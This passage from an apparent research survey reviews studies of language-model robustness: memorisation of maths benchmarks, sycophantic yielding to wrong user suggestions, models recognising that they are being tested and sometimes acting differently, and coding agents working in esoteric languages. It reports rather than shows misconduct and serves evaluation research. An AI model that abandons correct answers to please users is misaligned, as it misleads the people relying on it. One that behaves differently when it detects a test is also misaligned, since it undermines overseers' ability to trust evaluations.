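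### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

Neither larger numbers nor chance can explain why scores fell when a clause was added to the question. Ivanova and colleagues found these losses statistically significant for every model, and Długosz and colleagues didn't test them. The strongest rival explanation is that some of the added clauses were ambiguous.

The paper's examples vary in this respect. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" encourages that reading. In another, a shopper buys supplies at prices that apply "now", and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, so o1-preview was plainly wrong to reduce it to $261.90. The kiwi question falls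 between these two. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, but people seldom mention a detail for no reason, and school problems usually require every number they contain.

An informal replication in spring 2026 tried to measure how much ambiguity mattered. The original clauses had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 of the GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and accepted only 117 as irrelevant. One of these mentioned a bulk discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause stating that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three, because this could change the total.

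The falls were close to those in the 2024 study when all the clauses were included. But GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 0 to 2 points on the 117 accepted clauses, too little to distinguish from zero in the replication. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its smaller fall can't be due to newer training.

The replication has several weaknesses:

- A model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from the originals in ways that nobody can check.
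- On 117 questions, a fall of 2 points is only two or three wrong answers, and a real fall of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. A fall of 32 points, like GPT-4o's in 2024, would have been unmistakable.
- The two auditors often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6, as the second auditor, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, however.
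- The audit removed any clause that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation, which would include the most tempting of the irrelevant ones. The test therefore can't show how models handle a clause that is irrelevant but looks useful.

The 32-point fall is no longer good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't reason, since much of it probably came from questions that could be read in two ways. But ambiguity doesn't explain the mistake about last year's prices. A comparison with people, which is still missing, would help settle the kiwi question. If most people also subtract the five small kiwis, the clause is ambiguous; otherwise, the model made an error.

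Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, before asking the version with it. This barely helped Llama 3 8B or Phi-3-medium, but Gemma-2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, far above its 12.1% on ordinary GSM8K problems. It probably copied the steps in the examples, which here led to the right answer. So copying a pattern can raise a score on this test as well as lower it.

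### New questions for an old test

Templates reuse the original problems, so a model that has seen the original may still recognise the new version. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with GSM1k, an entirely new test of 1,205 problems that people wrote to imitate GSM8K. If the two tests are equally hard and a model does worse on GSM1k, its GSM8K score overstates its ability.

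The comparison is valid only if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one that took the same number of steps. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 to match the sizes. GSM-Symbolic was not adjusted in this way.

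Three further checks compared the new test with GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

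The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no gap. Each test has more than 1,200 separate problems, so for a model that scores about 90%, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A gap of 8 points is clear, but a gap of 1 or 2 could be chance.

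Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The answers in the two benchmarks match in size, so larger numbers are unlikely to explain the drop. This makes Phi-2 the best-supported case in this dispute of a model depending on familiar problems. But it solved more than half of the new problems, so a model can have an inflated score and still solve problems it has never seen.

An inflated score doesn't prove that the test questions leaked into the training data. The researchers also looked for the sign of exposure mentioned earlier by measuring how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models with larger gaps tended to assign it a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral-7B trained for mathematics had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, though their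 public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The company seems unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data of just one model. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of them no longer makes much difference.

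### Familiar problems that need another method

GSM1k can't detect whether a model has memorised methods, because the old methods still work on its questions. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students alter 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection based on American school competitions. The students wrote two new versions of each problem, staying as close as possible to the original text but changing the answer. The original method solves only one of the two versions.

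In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in 10 of them the three sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

The altered version picks three people to present in a specific order and asks for the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must still occupy consecutive seats, which has probability 1/12. But the second presenter must also sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

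Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the requirement that the three be neighbours as the whole condition and answered 1/12. This looks like a memorised method, since the model turned the new problem back into the old one. In 20 attempts, however, it answered correctly half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. The same model can therefore use the old method in one attempt and solve the problem in another.

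The scores, in per cent, are from early 2025:

| Model | Original | Altered, same method works | Altered, new method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The large falls in the last column could partly reflect difficulty, because the changed questions need a method that is harder by design. A student who had never seen the originals would also do worse on them. The wrong answers are better evidence of memorisation. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. With so few errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 64%. If it was 40%, memorisation accounted for about 9 points of o1-mini's fall, or roughly half.

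One of o1-mini's errors is hard to explain except by memorisation. The original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the altered one asked for only the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but then listed all the solutions, as the original problem had asked.

The researchers also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. This helped nearly every model when the same method still worked. When a new method was needed, the example corrected some wrong answers but turned a similar number of right ones wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points. The questions were equally hard with and without the example, so the example itself must have caused the new errors.

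The study's data contain an even cleaner test for memorised answers. MATH has a training set, which developers are free to use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out. The altered problems came from both. The scores of MetaMath-13B, a small model built for mathematics, show what plain memorisation looks like:

| | Problems from the training set | Problems from the test set |
|---|---|---|
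| Original | 32.3% | 5.2% |
| Altered, same method works | 7.3% | 7.8% |

The model lost 25 points on the problems it had probably trained on and none on the others. If the alterations had only made the problems harder, its score should have fallen on both sets. o1-mini lost 0.6 points on the first set and gained 2.6 on the second, so there is hardly any sign that it relied on stored answers.

All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are best read as history. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (November 2025) still cited earlier studies as showing that language models lack true mathematical understanding and only match complex patterns. The experiments above support the narrower conclusion that some small models had partly memorised popular tests, and some stronger ones occasionally applied a familiar method where it didn't fit. The encoded competition problems from 2026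 don't settle the question for newer models, because a model that has decoded an old problem can still recognise it.

Altering questions is still a useful way to test models. Huang and colleagues didn't let models run code, because a program that tries every possibility can solve many of the altered problems. A tester who allows tools would need problems that can't easily be solved this way, or the test would measure programming instead.

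### Other reasons for a fall

Before blaming memory, a tester has at least six other explanations to exclude. In the baker's problem, they might look like this:

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model fails with seven boxes today and succeeds tomorrow | Repeat identical questions to find the noise floor, and treat all versions of a problem as one group |
| Harder numbers | 67 boxes of 89 rolls | Match the sizes of the numbers, or provide a calculator |
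| Ambiguity | "Three of the rolls are burnt" | Have people answer, and drop questions on which they disagree |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Output limit | The reply stops at "6 × 8 =" | Count the replies that reach the limit, then raise it |
| Faulty answer extraction | "33 rolls remain out of 48", which the software marks as 48 | Have people read a sample of the replies marked wrong |

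Refusals bias the comparison when the change to the question causes them, as probably happened when Claude declined most of the encoded competition problems. Output limits also bias it, because a changed problem often takes more steps. The standard software for GSM8K stopped every reply after 256 tokens. Zhang, Da and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 when they noticed that it was cutting some models off mid-reasoning.

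A higher limit won't help a model that doesn't stop. Długosz and colleagues quote Phi-2's reply to a problem about hiring a car for six hours, with the first hour free. The model kept doubling the hourly price past the fortieth paid hour, though there were only five. Software that takes the last number in the reply would record an absurdly large price. Phi-2 did fail the problem, but that has nothing to do with whether it had seen the original.

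Extraction errors matter most when the original questions and the changed ones lead to different styles of reply. For a subset of models in the GSM1k study, people extracted answers by hand from replies in the wrong format, and the main findings didn't change.

These faults can hide a fall in score as well as create one. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B no longer showed a significant gap between the original questions and the new versions. But the model had begun to return many empty replies, and its score on the originals had dropped from 55% to 21%. The gap shrank mainly because the model now failed most questions in both sets.

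## Does the way a question is framed change the answer?

A paraphrase test rewrites the question. A framing test keeps the question word for word and changes something around it, such as the asker's stated belief, the model's role or signs that this is an exam. For the baker's problem, whose answer is 33, a tester might add one of these lines:

| Kind of framing | Added line |
|---|---|
| Stated belief | I think the answer is 48. |
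| Role | You are a cautious accountant. |
| Pressure, after the model has replied | That's wrong. Are you sure it isn't 48? |
| Tone | This homework is making me miserable. |
| Signs of a test | Question 7 of 20. Each question carries one mark. |

None of these lines affects how many rolls are left, so a model that answers 33 without the line and 48 with it has made an error. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to side with the user against the evidence.

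### When changing the answer is reasonable

The model can redo the baker's sum, so the asker's opinion adds almost nothing. On a question it can't settle, an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model puts the chance of "yes" at 70% for a yes-or-no question about a scan, and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time says "no". If the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the odds of "yes" become

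(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.26

which is a 21% chance, so the model should switch. If the asker is right only 60% of the time, "yes" is still 61% likely and the model should keep its answer. A model that starts 99.9% sure, as it might be about the rolls, should stay 99.1% sure even if the radiologist disagrees.

It matters how sure the model was beforehand. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test that offers models a new wrong option after they have answered, and compares their initial uncertainty with how often they switch. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty by asking each of 240 moral questions 21 times. When a user then expressed a fairly confident contrary opinion, the models changed their verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on questions where their 21 answers had been split than where all had agreed.

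It also matters whether a model changes a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for including changes from wrong to right in its overall sycophancy rate. On arithmetic, Huang and Zhang found that the same pressure had opposite effects on two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and dropped wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and dropped right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers would count both as the same fault. Short replies can also hide the difference, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that pushback caused more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong once models had room to finish reasoning.

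### Several wordings of each framing

The wording of a framing may have an effect separate from the framing itself. Suppose three wordings of "I believe it's 48" mislead a model 20%, 24% and 28% of the time, while three wordings of "an expert says it's 48" mislead it 22%, 26% and 30% of the time. On average, the expert framing misleads the model 2 percentage points more often, but a tester who tried only one wording of each could find anything from 10 points more to 6 points less. Testers can address this by writing several wordings of every framing and comparing how much the results vary between framings with how much they vary between wordings of the same framing.

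*Framing Matters* (2026) compares how often models change their decisions when a story is reframed and when it is only paraphrased. Value-laden wording changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while more vivid wording changed them no more often than paraphrasing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models gave different advice depending on whether the same odds were presented as gains or as losses. The effect persisted in the three models that were also tested with conversational rewordings, and it was larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

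Comparing the effect of framing with the effect of paraphrasing requires good paraphrases. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two conflicting instructions of equal rank, which the researchers framed as a pair of demands, as two personas or as one blended trait. They measured the distance between two sets of replies as half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each kind of reply occurred, so 0 means the frequencies were identical and 1 means the sets had no kind of reply in common. Changing the framing moved the replies by 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model, and paraphrasing moved them by 0.02 to 0.08. But the paraphrases changed only the phrase that connected the two instructions, so the range for paraphrasing is probably too low.

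### Five ways to suggest a wrong answer

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues tested five models that reason about images. They drew 462 questions from four sets, which covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and racial stereotypes. For each question, they suggested the same wrong answer in five ways: as a plain statement, as the user's belief, with strong conviction, on the user's claimed authority, and as what other people think. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong one. The suggestion came in the same message as the question, except in the last column, where it came after the model had answered.

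| Model | Statement | Belief | Conviction | Authority | Other people | Average | Average, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| Grok 4.2 | 53 | 29 | 25 | 39 | 39 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | 14 | 52 | 38 | 40 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79 | 30 | 18 | 51 | 39 | 43 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 44 | 53 | 65 | 69 | 60 | 54 |

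The plain statement hurt performance the most in four of the five models. This may be because "The answer is 48" reads like information supplied with the question, while "I'm certain it's 48" draws attention to a person who could be mistaken.

With the original wordings, the researchers could rank all five conditions, with a statistically significant gap between each and the next. They then wrote three more wordings of each condition and reran part of the test. The condition mattered more than the wording, but the wording mattered too. Measured in log-odds, the spread between conditions was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of one condition. For example, if a typical change of wording multiplied the odds of yielding by 1.5, raising a 40% rate to 50%, a typical change of condition would multiply the odds by about 2.3 (1.5 to the power 2.1), raising the same 40% rate to 61%.

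Part of the ranking also disappeared with the extra wordings. Statement and authority still differed from the rest, and other people's views still ranked above the user's belief, but conviction could no longer be distinguished from other people's views or from the user's belief. The earlier significance tests had accounted for chance differences between questions but not for the choice of wording.

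### Why start from correct answers?

For each model, Islam and colleagues kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure, which was 46% to 67% of them. If a model already gives the wrong answer that the user later suggests, its agreement doesn't show that it yielded. However, the filter leaves each model with a partly different set of questions, and only 127 of the 462 passed it for all five models.

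One correct answer can also be luck, especially on the pathology questions, which were all yes-or-no. The models got 53% to 66% of these right, when guessing would get about half. If a model can reliably answer some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 63% implies that it can answer 26% and guesses the other 74%, getting half of those (37% of the total) right. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. As noted earlier, lucky answers often change when the question is repeated, and on a yes-or-no question the only answer they can change to is the one the user suggested.

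That weakens the study's most alarming figure, the judges' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way on 96% of the pathology questions when a user objected after the first answer. In many of these cases, the model may have had little idea of the answer and deferred to a user who sounded sure. A later experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning under pressure with its own earlier correct reasoning, 79% of the wrong answers on mathematical figures became right again, but only 31% of those on pathology did.

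Two studies used better safeguards. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's line deleted and subtracted the share of answers that changed anyway. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a model's first answers in twelve other conversations about the same problem to judge whether it could solve that problem, so one lucky answer wasn't enough.

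The second safeguard made a large difference. On logic puzzles where several clues were needed to rule out the suggested answer, eight models with reasoning switched off adopted it in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't reliably solve. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also tested at maximum reasoning effort, where they solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted a wrong suggestion. So on questions that a model can check, the ability to work out the answer may largely prevent it from adopting wrong suggestions.

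### Does the kind of pressure matter?

Yang and colleagues used the same sentence to push the same answer in 13 conditions, and varied only what came before it. Models adopted that answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with emotional appeals and 12.9% with fallacies, such as false appeals to authority. The type of question explained over 50 times as much of the variation as the kind of pressure. Models conceded well-known facts 1.3% of the time, but on personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference 77% of the time.

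The contrast between this result and the large gaps between conditions in the image study may come from what each study varied. Yang and colleagues used the same direct suggestion in every condition, while Islam and colleagues changed how the suggestion was presented. Both results make sense if a model responds mainly to the suggested answer and how directly it is presented, and hardly at all to added pleading or bad arguments.

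Disputing an answer without offering another is a different kind of pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%. Models that resist one kind of pressure don't necessarily resist the other. Among ten models, Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how far contrary opinions moved a model and how far bare challenges did. The share of moral verdicts that GPT-5 Mini changed rose by 38 points when a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, but by only 5 points when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The two kinds of pressure still had distinct effects on new questions with a paraphrase of every line. However, when models had to answer yes or no, their rankings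 by susceptibility to each kind became more alike, so the answer format also matters.

### Challenges that escalate

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, April 2026) challenged models with philosophical arguments. In one item, the model first considers the view that its commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value. The user then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that such a commitment is only a story told afterwards, and asks whether this changes the model's position. The positions in these items are defensible and the questions have no single correct answer, so giving some ground isn't always a mistake. The table shows how often models gave way after one challenge, across 90 items.

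| Model | Gave way at least partly | Gave way completely |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 28.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9% | 6.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.7% | 12.2% |

Nemotron looks best in the first column and second worst in the other. The results in the first column depend heavily on what counts as partly giving way, and two people who labelled the same 30 replies agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had held its position. Resisting the first challenge was also a poor guide to resisting the next. After a second philosophical argument, Nemotron's position weakened further in 32% of cases, compared with 5% to 14% for the three other models that took this longer test.

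*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions with known corrections. Each question assumed something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A language model played a stubborn user who defended the false belief with a new argument at every turn, and the conversation ended when the tested model asserted the falsehood as its own view. By the fifth turn, this had happened on 25% of questions for GPT-5.6 Terra, 42% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the twenty-fifth turn, the rates were 65%, 74%, 92% and 97% respectively. Each figure includes 2 to 8 percentage points from questions where the model failed to give the correction at the start.

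Claude Sonnet 5 almost never conceded well-known facts in the scripted conversations of Yang and colleagues, even with its reasoning switched off. Tang and colleagues used different questions and an opponent that read each reply before choosing its next argument. Such an opponent searches for weaknesses, much as a test might search for damaging paraphrases. Tang and colleagues confirmed that fixed scripts caused far fewer collapses, so their rates with the adaptive opponent are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

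They also found that the model weakened its position in 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, a higher rate than for any other tactic. But the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation developed, and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. The scripted comparison is better evidence because it assigned the framings in advance, and it suggests that emotion adds little.

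Newer models generally seem to resist pressure better. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 38 models in a set of four-turn scenes, including one in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, while those released since mid-2025 gave way 23% of the time.

### Framing that suggests no answer

Roles and introductory sentences don't point to any particular answer, so they can change many answers without lowering accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, October 2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of answers without a statistically significant change in accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. However, adding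 a line that gave another model, Qwen3-VL, a persona did change its accuracy.

SlideChat's accuracy was 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it, so its answers depended little on the image. A model that relies on patterns in the questions might well be sensitive to a sentence placed before them. The study also didn't measure how often answers flip when the framing stays the same, so it's unclear how many of the flips the framing caused.

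A small informal experiment in mid-2026 tested which kinds of framing matter most. It applied 26 variations, from formatting to tone and sentiment, to prompts that tested 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. Presenting a prompt as hypothetical had the clearest effect, making models more sycophantic. More capable models were less affected, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The other variations didn't shift results in a consistent direction across models and tests. The experiment used only seven original prompts and made dozens of comparisons, so the result for hypothetical prompts needs follow-up and doesn't establish which kinds of framing matter most.

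### Questions that look like a test

If exam-like wording makes a model try harder or behave more carefully, its score won't reflect how it performs in ordinary use. Researchers have mostly studied the preliminary question of whether models can tell a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a record came from, and the record's score was the share of "test" verdicts. The paper summarised these scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 means guessing. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues (2025) found up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95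 on tasks where a model acts as an agent, but they used different records and questions.

The wording of the questions mattered here too, as using one fixed set for every model lowered the measured ability by up to 0.08. Which model had written a record accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations, and Claude's records looked more like real use to every judge. Models that seem to recognize tests may therefore sometimes be recognizing a writing style. Format is another easy clue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work on 37 open models whose verdicts mostly followed the benchmark's format.

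Models are much less likely to say they are being tested when nobody asks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks in under 5% of reasoning records in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) quotes a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's own tests. These rates are lower limits on how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without writing that down.

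A model can recognise a test without performing differently on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Experiments on whether recognition changes behaviour have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, and another in which it changed how often models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and another in which training on documents about test design made models score as safer without any such remarks.

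Most of this evidence concerns refusals and misconduct, and may not apply to accuracy on ordinary questions. To test accuracy, a tester could present each question in several exam-like and several everyday wordings, and ask the model in a separate conversation which versions look like a test. If the model identifies the exam-like versions but scores the same on both kinds, recognizing a test doesn't affect its accuracy. If its scores differ even on versions it can't tell apart, the wording affects its accuracy without the model recognizing a test.

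## How do you test a skill in a field the model has hardly seen?

If a model solves 95% of the problems in a programming test and 60% of those in a chemistry test, its reasoning may not carry over to chemistry, or the chemistry problems could just be harder. A matched-pair design deals with this by using the same problems and changing only the medium, such as the language or notation in which the model has to work. The tester poses each problem in a familiar medium and an unfamiliar one, then compares the results problem by problem. The baker's problem in English and in the invented words "tol ket mar vun bis rop" is one such pair.

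If a model fails the familiar version of a problem, comparing the two versions provides no evidence about transfer, because the model may not know how to solve the problem in any medium. A fair measure is therefore the share of problems solved in the familiar medium that the model also solves in the unfamiliar one. Suppose a strong model solves 80 of 100 problems in Python and 40 of those 80 in another language. A weak model solves 20 in Python and 5 of those 20 in the other language. The weak model has the smaller gap, 15 points against 40, but it transferred only a quarter of its Python solutions, compared with half for the strong model.

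### The same 80 problems in Python and Brainfuck

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave models 80 short programming problems in Python, in JavaScript and in five esoteric languages, whose inventors meant them as jokes or challenges. They released the study in March and have since revised it. Each of the five languages can express any computation that Python can, so every problem has a solution in all of them:

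- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells.
- **Befunge-98** lays the program out on a grid, and the computer can read it in any of four directions.
- **Whitespace** consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, in which flattering and insulting words set the values of the characters.

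In Python, the baker's sum is `print(6 * 8 - 15)`, which prints 33. The same calculation in Brainfuck is:

```
++++++[>++++++++<-]>---------------.
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `++++++` | Adds 6 to the first cell |
| `[>++++++++<-]` | Adds 8 to the second cell and takes 1 from the first, and repeats until the first cell is 0 |
| `>` | Moves to the second cell, which now holds 48 |
| `---------------` | Takes away 15, leaving 33 |
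| `.` | Prints character number 33 |

Character number 33 is an exclamation mark, so the program prints "!". To print "33", it would have to split the number into tens and units and convert each digit to its character number. Python does this automatically, but here it takes much more code than the sum itself.

Sharma and Chopra used the number of public repositories labelled with each language's name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for how rarely the language appears in training. In May 2026, there were 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. They argue that developers have no commercial reason to add the other five languages to later training.

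The models received the language's documentation and a description of the problem, and each program had to pass six tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11%, even with the best of five ways of prompting, some of which let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing what had gone wrong. The most problems any model solved was 9 in Befunge-98, 5 in Brainfuck, 2 in Shakespeare, 1 in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. All the solved problems were from the easiest quarter of the test.

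Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Copying answers from the prompt could explain the whole gain, because the examples listed for each language are among the 80 problems.

The matched Python scores in the revised *EsoLang-Bench* matter because an earlier abstract compared the esoteric scores with results of 85% to 95% on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different problems, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the language.

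### The same problems with tools

A programmer learning a new language would write a few lines, run them and keep notes. The models in EsoLang-Bench had little chance to do this. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). They left out the language Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs its programs, was too slow.

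For each language, each agent worked through all 80 problems in one long session and kept its files between problems. It could test its programs any number of times and had three attempts to pass the hidden tests for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99.7 |
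| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89 | 21 | 14 | 6 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 11.3 |

In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 solved at most 9 of the 80 problems in any of these languages. With tools, it missed one of 320 problems. The agents' scores also differed far more on this test than on a familiar one. All six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix faults in well-known Python projects.

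Totals from repeat sessions never differed by more than two problems. But agents reuse code within a session, so one good piece of code can decide dozens of results. The 80 results are therefore weaker evidence than 80 independent results would be, as with the 50 versions of each school problem.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing the language by hand. Instead, they wrote a Python program that output the program they needed, a method called metaprogramming, though nothing in their instructions suggested it. When asked for a Brainfuck program that adds two whole numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a generator in Python, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed. The generator could name each memory cell and track its contents, so the model didn't have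 to.

Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators. In Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also fell sharply in Befunge-98. Python itself wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. Together, the two studies give four results for GPT-5.4 on the same Brainfuck problems:

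| What GPT-5.4 could use | Solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five revisions after test results | 5 |
| Files and unlimited test runs, but no generators | 29 |
| All tools, including generators | 79 |

The steps in this table don't measure each tool's effect exactly. The studies used different instructions, and only the later one let agents carry work over between problems. The ban on generators also removed the agents' access to the command line, which they could have used for other things, such as running scripts to check their work. Losing that access may explain some of the 50-problem fall.

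The results for Whitespace show that a test without tools can be misleading. In the March study, every Whitespace program failed before it could run. Models kept adding visible characters, such as a line of explanation, which the interpreter rejected. Sharma and Chopra suggested that the models had seen too little Whitespace in training to learn its syntax. But with tools, three agents solved all 80 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 began by writing an 84-line program that turned readable instructions into spaces, tabs and line breaks. The earlier failures therefore probably came more from difficulty typing invisible characters than from difficulty programming.

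### Passing the method to weaker agents

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether three weaker agents could adopt the method. They gave the agents written advice based on Claude Opus 4.6's work, for example to build a generator and reuse its parts. In a separate condition, the agents also received some working helper code, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems they solved.

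| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
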